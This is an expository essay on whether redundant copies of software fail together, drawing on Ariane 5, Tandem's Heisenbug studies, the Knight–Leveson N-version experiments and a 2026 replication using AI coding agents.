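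No such checklist would have produced β = 1 for the Ariane units. The IEC restricted its method to hardware because it did not consider modelling software failures practicable, and it warned users not to treat the result as an overall failure rate that includes software. The method's title in IEC (2025), a draft of the next edition, still limits it to hardware-related failures. An engineer could therefore have correctly calculated a small β for a pair of inertial units, but that value would not have covered failures of the software inside them.

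The value p = 0.001 also needs care for a design fault. Engineers can estimate p for a breakdown from the record of many similar units, but for a design fault p depends on the inputs the program receives. The probability of this overflow was practically zero on an Ariane 4 trajectory and probably close to one on the planned Ariane 5 trajectory. With p near 1 and β = 1, the formula gives a probability near 1 that both units will fail. This shows why the backup could not lower the risk, but nobody could have used the formula to find out how large the risk was.

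### A shutdown rule for broken units

The overflow led to the loss of the rocket because the specification required the processor to stop after any exception. Lions wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal".

The rule works well if a part has broken. Suppose, for example, that a bad memory chip in the active unit causes an overflow. The shutdown keeps the unit from sending more wrong figures, the stored record of the exception helps engineers find the chip, and the rocket continues on the backup. Even a false alarm does little harm, since the backup is working.

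Nothing in either unit had broken on Flight 501, and Lions described them as "two still healthy critical units of equipment". Shutting them down ended calculations of attitude and velocity that had been correct until then, rather than isolating a defective part. Switching off one unit was safe only if the other kept running, but both had the same program and the same shutdown rule, so both switched off.

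The backup may even have made the system more fragile in this respect. An engineer designing a rocket with a single inertial unit would hardly have programmed it to shut down after every exception, because nothing could have replaced it. The rule made sense only with two units, and it made losing either one more likely.

Lions traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. He criticised the view behind the specification, which was that software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault. Anyone who accepts this view will treat an exception as a sign of broken hardware, so shutting down the unit will seem reasonable. Lions did not blame the supplier of the units, which had followed its specification.

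The project had reason to doubt that an exception always meant broken hardware. Its programmers had added checks to some of the conversions, so they knew that an ordinary calculation in a healthy unit could in principle raise an exception. Yet the rules treated an exception in an unchecked conversion the same way as a broken chip.

The board preferred to presume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct. It had reason to believe that the opposite presumption, that software is correct until shown to be faulty, was also common in other parts of the Ariane 5 software. It recommended that the programme reconsider which components it treated as critical and take software failures into account, particularly single points of failure, meaning components whose failure alone can bring down the whole system. The two inertial units ran the same program,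 so the program was a single point of failure even though the hardware was duplicated.

### Le Lann's rule: prove or diversify

Le Lann agreed with the board's presumption but thought it too narrow. He believed engineers should presume that the design of the whole computing system, including the sizes they have chosen for its components, is faulty until they have shown otherwise. He derived a rule for using redundancy from this principle.

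Designers of a redundant system usually assume that at most f of its n units will fail. Le Lann argued that this assumption makes no sense unless they can demonstrate that no single fault will make all n units fail identically. In his view, designers may use identical units if they prove that they have avoided faults in the requirements, design, sizing and implementation, because the units then only have to deal with breakdowns. Without that proof, they must use diversified redundancy, meaning units of different designs, so that a fault in one is less likely to be in the others. The Ariane programme had neither the proof nor diversified units. Le Lann compared using identical units without a proof to "building on quicksand", and observed that many supposedly fault-tolerant systems did this.

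Adding more identical units does not protect against a design fault either. Le Lann criticised the small number of inertial units, but said that a larger number would not have saved this flight. Five identical units would all have overflowed within a fraction of a second. Voting would not have helped, since it works only if most of the units are right.

Le Lann is not quite consistent about this. In a passage on the main computer, he writes that comparing the outputs of several inertial units, for instance by majority vote, would have compensated for the missing check on BH. His own rule implies that it would not have, because none of the identical units would have had a correct output to compare. Comparison could have worked only if the units had different designs.

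The rule is sound as a warning, but the first option is harder than it looks. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but cannot by itself show that the specification describes the real flight. A proof that BH stays within 16 bits on an Ariane 4 trajectory would have been valid but would not have protected Ariane 5. Le Lann knew this, so he included the requirements among the things designers have to get right, and wanted them to ask the client explicitly for the range of horizontal velocities on the new rocket. That question would very likely have exposed the fault, but somebody must first recognise that horizontal velocity matters, and no proof can guarantee that the list of such questions is complete. Le Lann also conceded that methods for proving whole systems had emerged only recently, and that nobody could blame the engineers for not having used them.

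Le Lann allowed that experience can sometimes take the place of proof. Ariane 4 had no such proof either, but he thought that its many launches had removed faults and might have produced comparable confidence, though at greater cost. That confidence did not apply to a new trajectory, so Ariane 5 needed either a new demonstration or a second design.

A second design does not guarantee protection. Le Lann claimed only that diversified units would tolerate unknown faults with a "sufficiently 'high' probability". In the beta-factor model, diversity is an attempt to lower β from 1. How far β falls depends on how often people who write separate programs for the same task make mistakes that show up on the same inputs.

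## Software faults that identical copies survive, and others that they repeat

The argument for a double failure depends on both units meeting the same trigger and responding in the same way. The Ariane overflow met both conditions, but many software faults do not. When an error in the shared program stops one copy, an identical copy often keeps working. The best evidence comes from a computer manufacturer that had duplicated its programs for a different reason.

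### Faults that disappear on a second attempt

The American company Tandem Computers built machines for work that had to continue without interruption, such as processing transactions. Each critical program ran as two identical copies, called processes, on separate processors. The primary process did the work and regularly sent records of its progress, called checkpoints, to the backup. If the primary detected a serious error, it stopped, and the backup continued from the last checkpoint. The arrangement resembled the one on Ariane 5, where a unit with an error also shut itself down, and both were designed with hardware failures in mind.

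In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985), a Tandem employee, analysed failures reported to the company over seven months from more than 2,000 systems. He estimated that about 50,000 hardware faults had occurred and that, because components were duplicated, fewer than one in a thousand had interrupted service. Software accounted for 25% of the outages he examined in detail, and hardware for 18%. He found the software figure surprisingly low, because Tandem supplied about 4 million lines of code, which he guessed contained several thousand faults.

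He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of fault. A "Bohrbug", named after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, makes the program fail every time it repeats the same operation. A "Heisenbug", named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, depends on temporary conditions, such as the order of two events or the amount of free memory, and usually disappears when the program retries the operation.

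A common kind of Heisenbug is the race condition, in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Suppose two processes each have to add 1 to a stored count of 10, so that it ends at 12. If both read the 10 before either has written its result, both will write 11. This error may occur only when the two processes act within a few millionths of a second of each other, so a second attempt will probably give 12.

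Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs, because ordinary testing easily finds Bohrbugs. To check this, he examined the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. Whenever one of its processes stopped, a partner process retried the operation. He counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the partner failed as well, which happened with only 1 of 132 faults.

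The result comes from a single program, and the method probably favoured Heisenbugs. An error log records events, so an elusive fault can go on producing entries for years, while engineers can quickly find and remove one that appears on every attempt. Other counts are less favourable. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) cites an analysis of 520 software faults from 18 NASA space missions, of which 61.4% were clearly Bohrbugs. Another 36.5% were "Mandelbugs", a broader class of faults with complex triggers that includes race conditions. The NASA analysis is probably the better comparison for a launcher, since a spacecraft's software does not get years of daily use on thousands of machines.

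Some faults do not fit either of Gray's classes well. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* describes a scheme by Chandra and Chen that adds faults triggered by conditions in the program's environment that do not pass quickly. For example, if a program has gradually used up all its available memory, an immediate retry will also fail. Chandra and Chen disagreed that most faults remaining in finished software are transient.

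### What Tandem's backups did differently

Lee and Iyer (1995), in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They took 200 problem reports from about four months in 1991, each describing a processor that had stopped, apparently because of a fault in Tandem's operating system. Analysts had traced 153 of the reports to specific software faults and believed that another 26 had a software cause they had not yet found. The remaining 21 had other causes, mainly broken hardware and operating mistakes.

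The 179 software reports described 174 separate failures. Lee and Iyer excluded five that they could not classify or that had occurred during a restart. In 138 of the remaining 169 failures, or 82%, only one processor stopped and the rest of the system continued.

The 138 cases include 28 in which the backup never attempted the task that had stopped the primary, for instance because the task was an operator's command that the system did not resubmit automatically. In another 22, the process that failed was itself a backup. Lee and Iyer regarded these 22 failures as a drawback of the method, because the extra code needed to run processes in pairs had introduced faults of its own. Excluding the first group lowers the survival rate to 78%, and excluding both lowers it to 74%. But Tandem's engineers thought that customers reported only about a fifth of software failures and that most of the unreported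 ones had stopped a single processor. If so, the true rate could be as high as 96%.

The clearest evidence is a smaller group of 40 failures in which the backup repeated the same task without the fault recurring. In 17 other cases, the same fault stopped both the primary and the backup. In these two groups, the identical copy survived 40 of 57 times, or about 70%.

One of the 40 shows how this can happen. A process asked for a buffer, a block of memory for temporary data, when its processor was so busy that none was free. Because of a fault, the routine that hands out buffers reported success anyway. The process then used a meaningless memory address, and the processor stopped. The backup ran the same faulty routine on another processor, where a buffer was probably available, so the fault did no harm.

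In another failure, a coding error copied one byte too many and damaged a marker at the end of a buffer. The primary finished its task and sent the result to the backup in a checkpoint before it detected the damage and stopped. The checkpoint did not include the marker, so the backup continued without trouble.

Lee and Iyer attributed much of the protection to the "loose coupling" of the processors. Each had its own memory, workload and sequence of events, so the backup ran the same program in a different state, with different memory contents and different progress on its tasks. Gray had contrasted this with lockstep operation, in which two processors carry out the same instructions at the same time. Lockstep protects well against a broken processor, but the two states are identical, so he expected both copies to "fail in exactly the same way".

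These results also provide an estimate of β, the share of failures with a common cause. For a design fault like Ariane's, β is 1. In the Tandem study, 31 of the 169 software failures stopped more than one processor, which gives a β of about 0.18, or 0.26 (31 of 119) after both exclusions. A second identical copy therefore survived most of the failures, but β was still far above the 0.005 to 0.05 that the IEC's checklist gives for computer hardware. A third copy might not have helped much because, as Lee and Iyer pointed out, a fault that had stopped two processes could stop three.

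### Changing the input on purpose

Tandem's backups ran under different conditions by chance. Paul Ammann and John Knight, at the University of Virginia, proposed creating such differences deliberately by running the same program on slightly altered input, a technique they called data diversity. Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987) includes the results of a pilot study.

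The alteration must not change what the data mean for the task. For example, a sensor reading is accurate only to within some tolerance, so a program can use any value in that range. If only the relative positions of a set of points matter, a program can shift or rotate the whole set. In the version that Ammann and Knight tested, called a retry block, the program runs once and an acceptance test checks the result. If the result fails, the system alters the input and runs the program again, repeating this until a result passes or time runs out. In a second version, several copies run in parallel on differently altered inputs, and the system takes a vote on their results.

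The method works only if the altered input falls outside the failure region, the set of inputs that make the program fail. Ammann and Knight plotted slices through several such regions. The two they showed contained no working inputs at the resolution used. They could map one with test points 0.2 apart, but the other was so small that the points had to be 0.000001 apart. A slight change easily moves an input out of a region that small but may leave it well inside a larger one.

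Let p be the probability that the program fails on the original input, and let Q be the probability that an altered input fails too, given that the original did. Q is close to 1 deep inside a large region and may be much lower near an edge. With n retries and a perfect acceptance test, the result is

P(system fails) = p × average of Qⁿ

The fraction of failures that remain after n retries is the average of Qⁿ, not the nth power of the average Q. Suppose that a single retry prevents half of all failures. If Q is 0.5 for every failure, three retries leave 0.5³, or one eighth, of them. But if Q is 0 for half of the failures and 1 for the other half, three retries still leave half, because the inputs with Q = 1 are too deep in the failure region for any small change to help.

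The pilot study used seven known faults in programs that students had written for an earlier experiment. Part of the input was a list of radar points, with coordinates between −40 and 40. The system altered it by moving each point a fixed distance in a random direction. Four of the faults disappeared after one retry, even when the distance was only 0.001. The other three were more stubborn, as the share of failures that remained shows:

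| Fault | Distance 0.001, one retry | Distance 0.001, three retries | Distance 0.1, one retry | Distance 0.1, three retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 100% | 99% | 87% | 75% |
| 7.1 | 92% | 80% | 26% | 3% |
| 9.1 | 99% | 97% | 39% | 7% |

Moving the points farther helped much more than retrying at the smallest distance. Seven faults are too few to predict how the method would perform on other software, and the calculation assumed a perfect acceptance test.

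Small alterations of this kind would not have saved Flight 501, because the rocket really was moving fast horizontally. If BH grew in proportion to the time since lift-off, reducing it by 1% would have delayed the overflow by only about 0.3 seconds. Keeping BH below the limit would have meant reducing it by about 26%, far beyond the tolerance of an instrument accurate enough for steering.

A more radical change to the data might have worked in principle. Ammann and Knight allowed any alteration that preserves the information in the data, including a rotation of the axes. If BH depended on the velocity along one horizontal axis, and the rocket was travelling along that axis, turning the axis by 45 degrees would have reduced BH by about 29%, slightly more than was needed to avoid the overflow. Lions does not describe BH in enough detail to settle whether this was possible. In any case, engineers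 who saw a reason to include such a rotation would already have suspected that BH could become too large, and could have checked its range instead.

### Three backups that repeated the fault

On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included a waypoint for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, whose code, DVL, is also the code for Deauville in France. According to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, the software confused the two and calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it. The primary system raised an exception and disconnected itself. The backup then received the same plan and did the same. Both systems were lost less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

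NATS, the company that runs the service, found that the backup had separate hardware, power and data feeds but had "applied the same logic". The supplier had inadvertently omitted a required step from the code that would have dealt with the plan. Restarting did not help, because the system kept receiving the same message until engineers isolated it. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018. The CAA estimated that its failure disrupted the journeys of over 700,000 people.

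Laboratory testing revealed the second case. A Boeing 787 airliner has four main generator control units, one for each engine-mounted generator. Each contained a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four units had been switched on at the same time, all four would have entered this mode at once. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded in the Federal Register (2015) that the aircraft would then lose all its alternating-current power, in any phase of flight, and that the crew could lose control. It ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this order with a requirement to install new software. The FAA did not explain the 248-day figure, but it matches the time a signed 32-bit counter takes to overflow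 if it counts hundredths of a second (2³¹ / 100 seconds is about 248.6 days).

In the third case, the two failures were much further apart. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled without warning, so the operators did not notice that high-voltage lines were failing. The server running the program failed at 14:41, and the backup server that took over failed 13 minutes later. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, found that the alarm program had moved to the backup "intact" and "while still stalled". The silent alarms were one of several causes of a blackout that cut off 50 million people.

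The original fault was a race condition. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), two processes could write to the same data at once if certain events coincided within milliseconds, and the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The manufacturer, GE Energy, had recorded more than three million hours of operation without seeing this happen, and its engineers had to slow the program down artificially to reproduce it. The fault was a typical Heisenbug, and a backup that had started the alarm program afresh would very probably have survived it.

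### Shared triggers and private ones

In these cases the trigger was in something both copies shared, whereas in Tandem's successes it was in the private state of one copy. The trigger in the UK failure was in the flight plan, which both systems received, and on Flight 501 it was in the rocket's motion, which both inertial units measured. Separate power supplies or sensors did not prevent either failure. In the Tandem machine, the missing buffer was in one processor's memory, and the backup ran on another processor.

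Copies that keep separate state can also end up in the same state. Each generator control unit on the 787 had its own counter, but counters that start together and run at the same rate hold the same value. If technicians had switched on each unit a day after the previous one, the units would have stopped a day apart. Gray listed counter overflow among the faults that usually disappear on a retry. That is reasonable if the backup's counter holds a different value, but not if both counters hold the same one. At FirstEnergy, the takeover copied the problem from one server to the other.

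Designers of a standby system therefore have to decide how much of the primary's state to copy to the backup. A backup that receives all of it can continue without a break, but may also receive any errors in that state. Gray preferred to copy very little. In the design he recommended, the backup process starts with no information about the unfinished work, and the database cancels whatever the primary left half done and repeats it from the original requests.

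An inertial unit in flight cannot start again in this way, as a bank transfer can. Ariane's backup unit kept its own running sum, so it did not have to take over the active unit's state. If the fault had been a race condition in one unit, the other might well have continued working.

Gray explained the small number of Bohrbugs by saying that testing and long use would already have exposed them. This is convincing only for inputs similar to those the software has already processed, and Ariane 5's horizontal velocities were not similar. Tandem's survival rates come from software in everyday use, so they are a poor guide to how well a duplicate protects against software faults on a first flight.

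## Do separately written programs fail independently?

On Flight 501 and at UK air traffic control, the backup repeated the fault because it ran the same program. An obvious remedy is to give the backup a different program, which engineers call design diversity. Le Lann's rule required this for any design without a proof. The idea is older than electronic computers. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two computers for one calculation, though by "computer" he meant a person.

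The best-known form of redundancy using separately written programs is N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in the 1970s. N teams each write a program for the same specification without consulting one another. The programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority result. With three programs, the vote fails only if at least two of them fail on the same input.

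If the programs fail independently, the gain is very large. Suppose each of three programs fails on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that at least two fail on the same input is then

3p² − 2p³

or about 0.000003 if p is 0.001. Voting would cut failures by a factor of more than 300. Some advocates expected so much from this independence assumption that they proposed testing the individual programs less. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a suggestion to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

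Keeping the teams apart prevents them from copying each other's mistakes, but they can still make the same mistake separately, just as students in different exam rooms may all get the hardest question wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program that had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company. An earlier experiment had used the same problem, so Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities from the specification beforehand.

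The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. They estimated that a million inputs, each representing an unusual radar event, corresponded to about twenty years of operation.

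Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures.

Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often programs would fail together if their failures were independent. They calculated the probability P₀ that no program fails on an input and the probability P₁ that exactly one does, so the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. For a million inputs, their result implies about 126 joint failures, but the actual number was 1,255.

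If the programs failed independently, the number of inputs on which at least two failed would typically vary by about √126, or 11, around its expected value. The observed excess was 100.51 times that variation, and 2.33 times would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so a common background at one university does not explain why programs failed together so often. In one million tests, one Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together about twice (2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000), but they did so 325 times.

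Some faults were ordinary slips. One programmer passed a function the y-coordinate of the wrong point, which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were subtler. One condition required programs to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they can do by computing the angle at one of the points. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at an end. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

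Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a cosine hardly changes near 0 or 180 degrees. The cosines of 0.01 and 0.02 degrees differ by less than 0.0000001, and the required comparison function ignored very small differences. This fault caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but two or more of the four programs failed together on only eight inputs. The same misconception can therefore cause few joint failures if it affects a different part of each program.

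About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests catch many individual slips, while misconceptions are more likely to survive. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a similar result from a German reactor experiment. Problems in the specification, which the programs shared, caused only 12 of the 104 faults originally found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

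### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Critics mainly objected that the students had not used proper N-version programming. Avizienis called their method a "casual programming process" and conjectured that UCLA's stricter rules would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests quite inadequate for critical systems. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's published definition, and that the 200 tests were only a final check on programs the students had already tested. The students' programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in a UCLA experiment by Kelly, though Knight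 and Leveson acknowledged that Kelly's test cases might have been deliberately difficult.

The critics also pointed to contrary results from UCLA, where six teams had written flight-control programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that this counted faults, whereas independence concerns failures. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and they found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for such shared failures. They also doubted that the programs differed much, because the 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms.

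Joseph raised a point about the definition of failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, no wrong answer gets a majority, and the voter can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has still failed. Either view can be right depending on the system, because a reactor can shut down when its programs disagree, but a rocket in flight still needs an answer.

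The critics were right that the experiment was small. The programs had fewer than about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. But the UCLA experiments had also used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied, and they never claimed that N-version programming was useless.

According to Knight and Leveson, researchers in a larger experiment also rejected the hypothesis that separately written versions fail independently. Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, studied 20 versions of an aerospace program written by 60 programmers at four universities. The group included Kelly, one of the critics.

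Better methods seem to help, as the critics had argued. Bishop reports an experiment by Lyu that used a stricter process and much more testing. At the end, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. After the first of two rounds of acceptance tests, an average group of three programs was about 13 times as reliable as a single program. Bishop still concluded that nobody could assume independence.

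### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a general reason to expect this result. They imagined a large population of programmers who could each write a program for the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of these programs that fail on it. No program fails on an input with θ = 0, and three in ten fail on an input with θ = 0.3.

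Now choose two programs at random, without letting the choice of one influence the other. For a particular input x, the probability that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)². On any one input, then, the two programs do fail independently. But a system in use meets many inputs, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all of them, written E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives

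P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the average failure probability squared, which is the predicted probability of joint failure if the programs fail independently. The second term is the error in that prediction. Because it is a variance, it cannot be negative, so under this model separately written programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true of a real task.

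Suppose that θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on all the others. The average failure probability of one program is

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

and the probability that two programs both fail is

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

When one program fails, the input must be among the difficult 1%, where the other program has a one in ten chance of failing too. Both programs therefore fail with probability 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. This is a tenth of the probability for two identical copies, 0.001, but a hundred times the probability if failures were independent, 0.001² = 0.000001. It is close to the beta-factor model's result for β = 0.1, although here the programs contain no copied code and no single event affects both units.

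A low failure rate does not make programs independent. If θ were 0.1 on only 0.01% of inputs, each program would fail a hundred times less often, but when one failed, the other would still fail one time in ten.

Some inputs can be harder than others for reasons besides the programmers' misconceptions. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found programs that failed on the same inputs because of apparently different logical errors. They concluded that some special cases cause trouble in several parts of a solution.

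Bishop describes another mechanism, called error masking. Suppose an output is true if condition A or condition B is true. Whenever B is true, the output is true regardless of A, so an error in A is invisible. If B is false on 10% of inputs, and each of two programs independently gets A wrong on 1% of inputs, each program visibly fails on 0.1% of them. If these failures were independent, the programs would fail together with probability 0.000001. The probability is instead 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, ten times as high, because errors in both programs are visible on the same inputs, those where B is false.

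The radar problem combines many conditions in this way. Bishop thought it might be something of a worst case for masking, which is a good reason not to apply Knight and Leveson's tenfold excess of joint failures to other software. Separately written programs still can't be assumed to fail independently, because programs for NASA's problem, which was less prone to masking, also failed together.

In the model, extra programs can also do harm. On an input with θ = 0.6, a single program fails with probability 0.6, but a majority of three fails with probability 3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ = 0.648. With more programs the probability approaches 1, because most programmers get this input wrong. Voting helps on inputs where θ is below one half, and most of all where it is small.

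Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs, with an average failure probability of 0.0002, would be needed to bring the failure probability of their vote below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently. No data existed on how much difficulty varies, so Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread, and with that spread 17 programs were needed.

Nobody can use the formula to predict how reliable a particular pair of programs will be. Measuring θ for a single input would take a large number of separately written programs, so a team about to write two cannot find the variance.

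### Methods that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same population, so an input that was hard for one team was equally hard for another. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped this assumption in 1989. If one team has to use method A and the other method B, such as different languages or test procedures, each method has its own difficulty function. Littlewood and colleagues give the result:

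P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if programs from the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. In the earlier example, suppose that both methods have θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs but share only half of these inputs. The probability of a joint failure falls from 0.0001 to 0.005 × 0.1² = 0.00005. If they share none, the probability is zero, which is lower than if the programs failed independently.

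Separately written programs can contain different faults that never make both programs wrong at once. Bishop describes pairs of faults in programs for a reactor protection system where one program's error always produced a 1 and the other's always a 0, so at most one of the two could be wrong at a time.

Engineers cannot count on negative covariance, however, because they would need to know in advance which inputs each method makes difficult. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it for a real system. The less common method may also produce worse programs, which can cancel the benefit of using different methods. Littlewood and colleagues also noted that when three programs decide by majority vote, using three methods would in some cases be worse than using one. It is safer to conclude that deliberate differences usually help a pair of programs, but by an amount nobody can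 know beforehand.

It also matters what differs between the versions. Using different languages protects against compiler faults and some kinds of slip, but a programmer who forgets the 180-degree case will forget it in any language. Separate teams don't help if the specification is wrong, because they will all implement the same error.

### One good program or three ordinary ones

Programs that do not fail independently can still be worth combining. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several ordinary programs combined by a vote are more reliable than one program written to the highest standard, and cheaper in the long run where failures are expensive.

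The data from the 1986 experiment support the first half of this argument. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that a single program failed on about 698 inputs per million on average, while three programs voting by majority failed on about 37. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have reduced failures to about 1.1 per million on average, a factor of more than 600. The actual reduction was much smaller but still very useful.

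These figures are averages over all possible groups of three programs, but a project builds only one group. Some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The average also depends heavily on one bad program, which failed 9,656 times. Littlewood and colleagues found that the factor drops from 19 to 11 without it. Voting is very effective at removing the errors of a poor program that fails alone, but finding and discarding that program would remove them too.

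Hatton expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst programs from the 1986 set one by one, to simulate a better development process. The advantage fell to a factor of 7, then rose irregularly, reaching 92 at one point. In the data from NASA's 20 programs, the factor ranged from 2 to 64, depending on which sensor failures the test simulated, and tended to be higher where the individual programs were less reliable. The two sets of data therefore suggest opposite trends, and neither experiment was designed to test Hatton's expectation.

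The comparison must also account for the cost of writing three programs. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, cites a 2001 analysis by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who concluded that a fixed budget is almost always better spent on one program than on three with a vote. Hatton reached the opposite conclusion because he took a different view of what the extra money can buy. One program is the better choice if more testing keeps improving it at a good rate, but a second or third program may be the better investment once testing finds only rare faults that hardly affect reliability. Neither side has shown that its answer holds for software in general.

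### Reliability too high to test

For the most dangerous systems, engineers need both a program that rarely fails and evidence that its failures are extremely rare. Civil airliners are usually required to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. N-version programming once seemed to offer a way to demonstrate this. A team could feasibly test each program to a modest level of reliability, then multiply the failure probabilities.

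Multiplying the failure probabilities of separately written programs gives the probability that they all fail together only if the programs fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) showed that engineers cannot confirm this independence by testing. They would have to measure how often the programs fail together, but if the system is as reliable as they hope, joint failures are so rare that no feasible test will produce any.

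Butler and Finelli gave an example in which each program fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour. If three such programs failed independently, joint failures would occur at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 300 times higher, a hundred years of testing (about 876,000 hours) would still produce only 0.09 joint failures on average. The test would have about a 92% chance of producing none. Engineers might take a test with no joint failures as proof of independence and claim that the system is more reliable than it is.

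An experiment can therefore disprove independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but it cannot confirm independence at this level of reliability. Results from less reliable programs cannot settle the question either, because the rare faults left in a very good program may not behave like the more common faults in a poor one.

A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ is just as impossible to measure for a single program. Butler and Finelli objected to giving diverse software a reliability figure that nobody could check. They did not recommend against using such software, and they expected engineers to keep using it on its intuitive merits.

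### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

Cost was always an obstacle to N-version programming, but AI coding agents can now write a program of this size cheaply. In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, definition of failure and number of test inputs. They combined five agent systems, such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 underlying models and asked each combination for a program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case screening.

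These programs did not fail independently either. Two or more failed on 429 of the million inputs, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986, but the excess is still 29 times the typical chance variation. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the excess. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

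Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, but the circumcircle has a radius of 5.05. A program with this fault may wrongly report that the points do not fit.

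Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a less common fault, where the specification didn't say which of two angles to use, but not for the fault involving circles. There the agents misunderstood the geometry, much as the students had misunderstood the case of three points in a line.

Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs with a majority vote. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million and groups averaged 131, with 11,844 groups never failing. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

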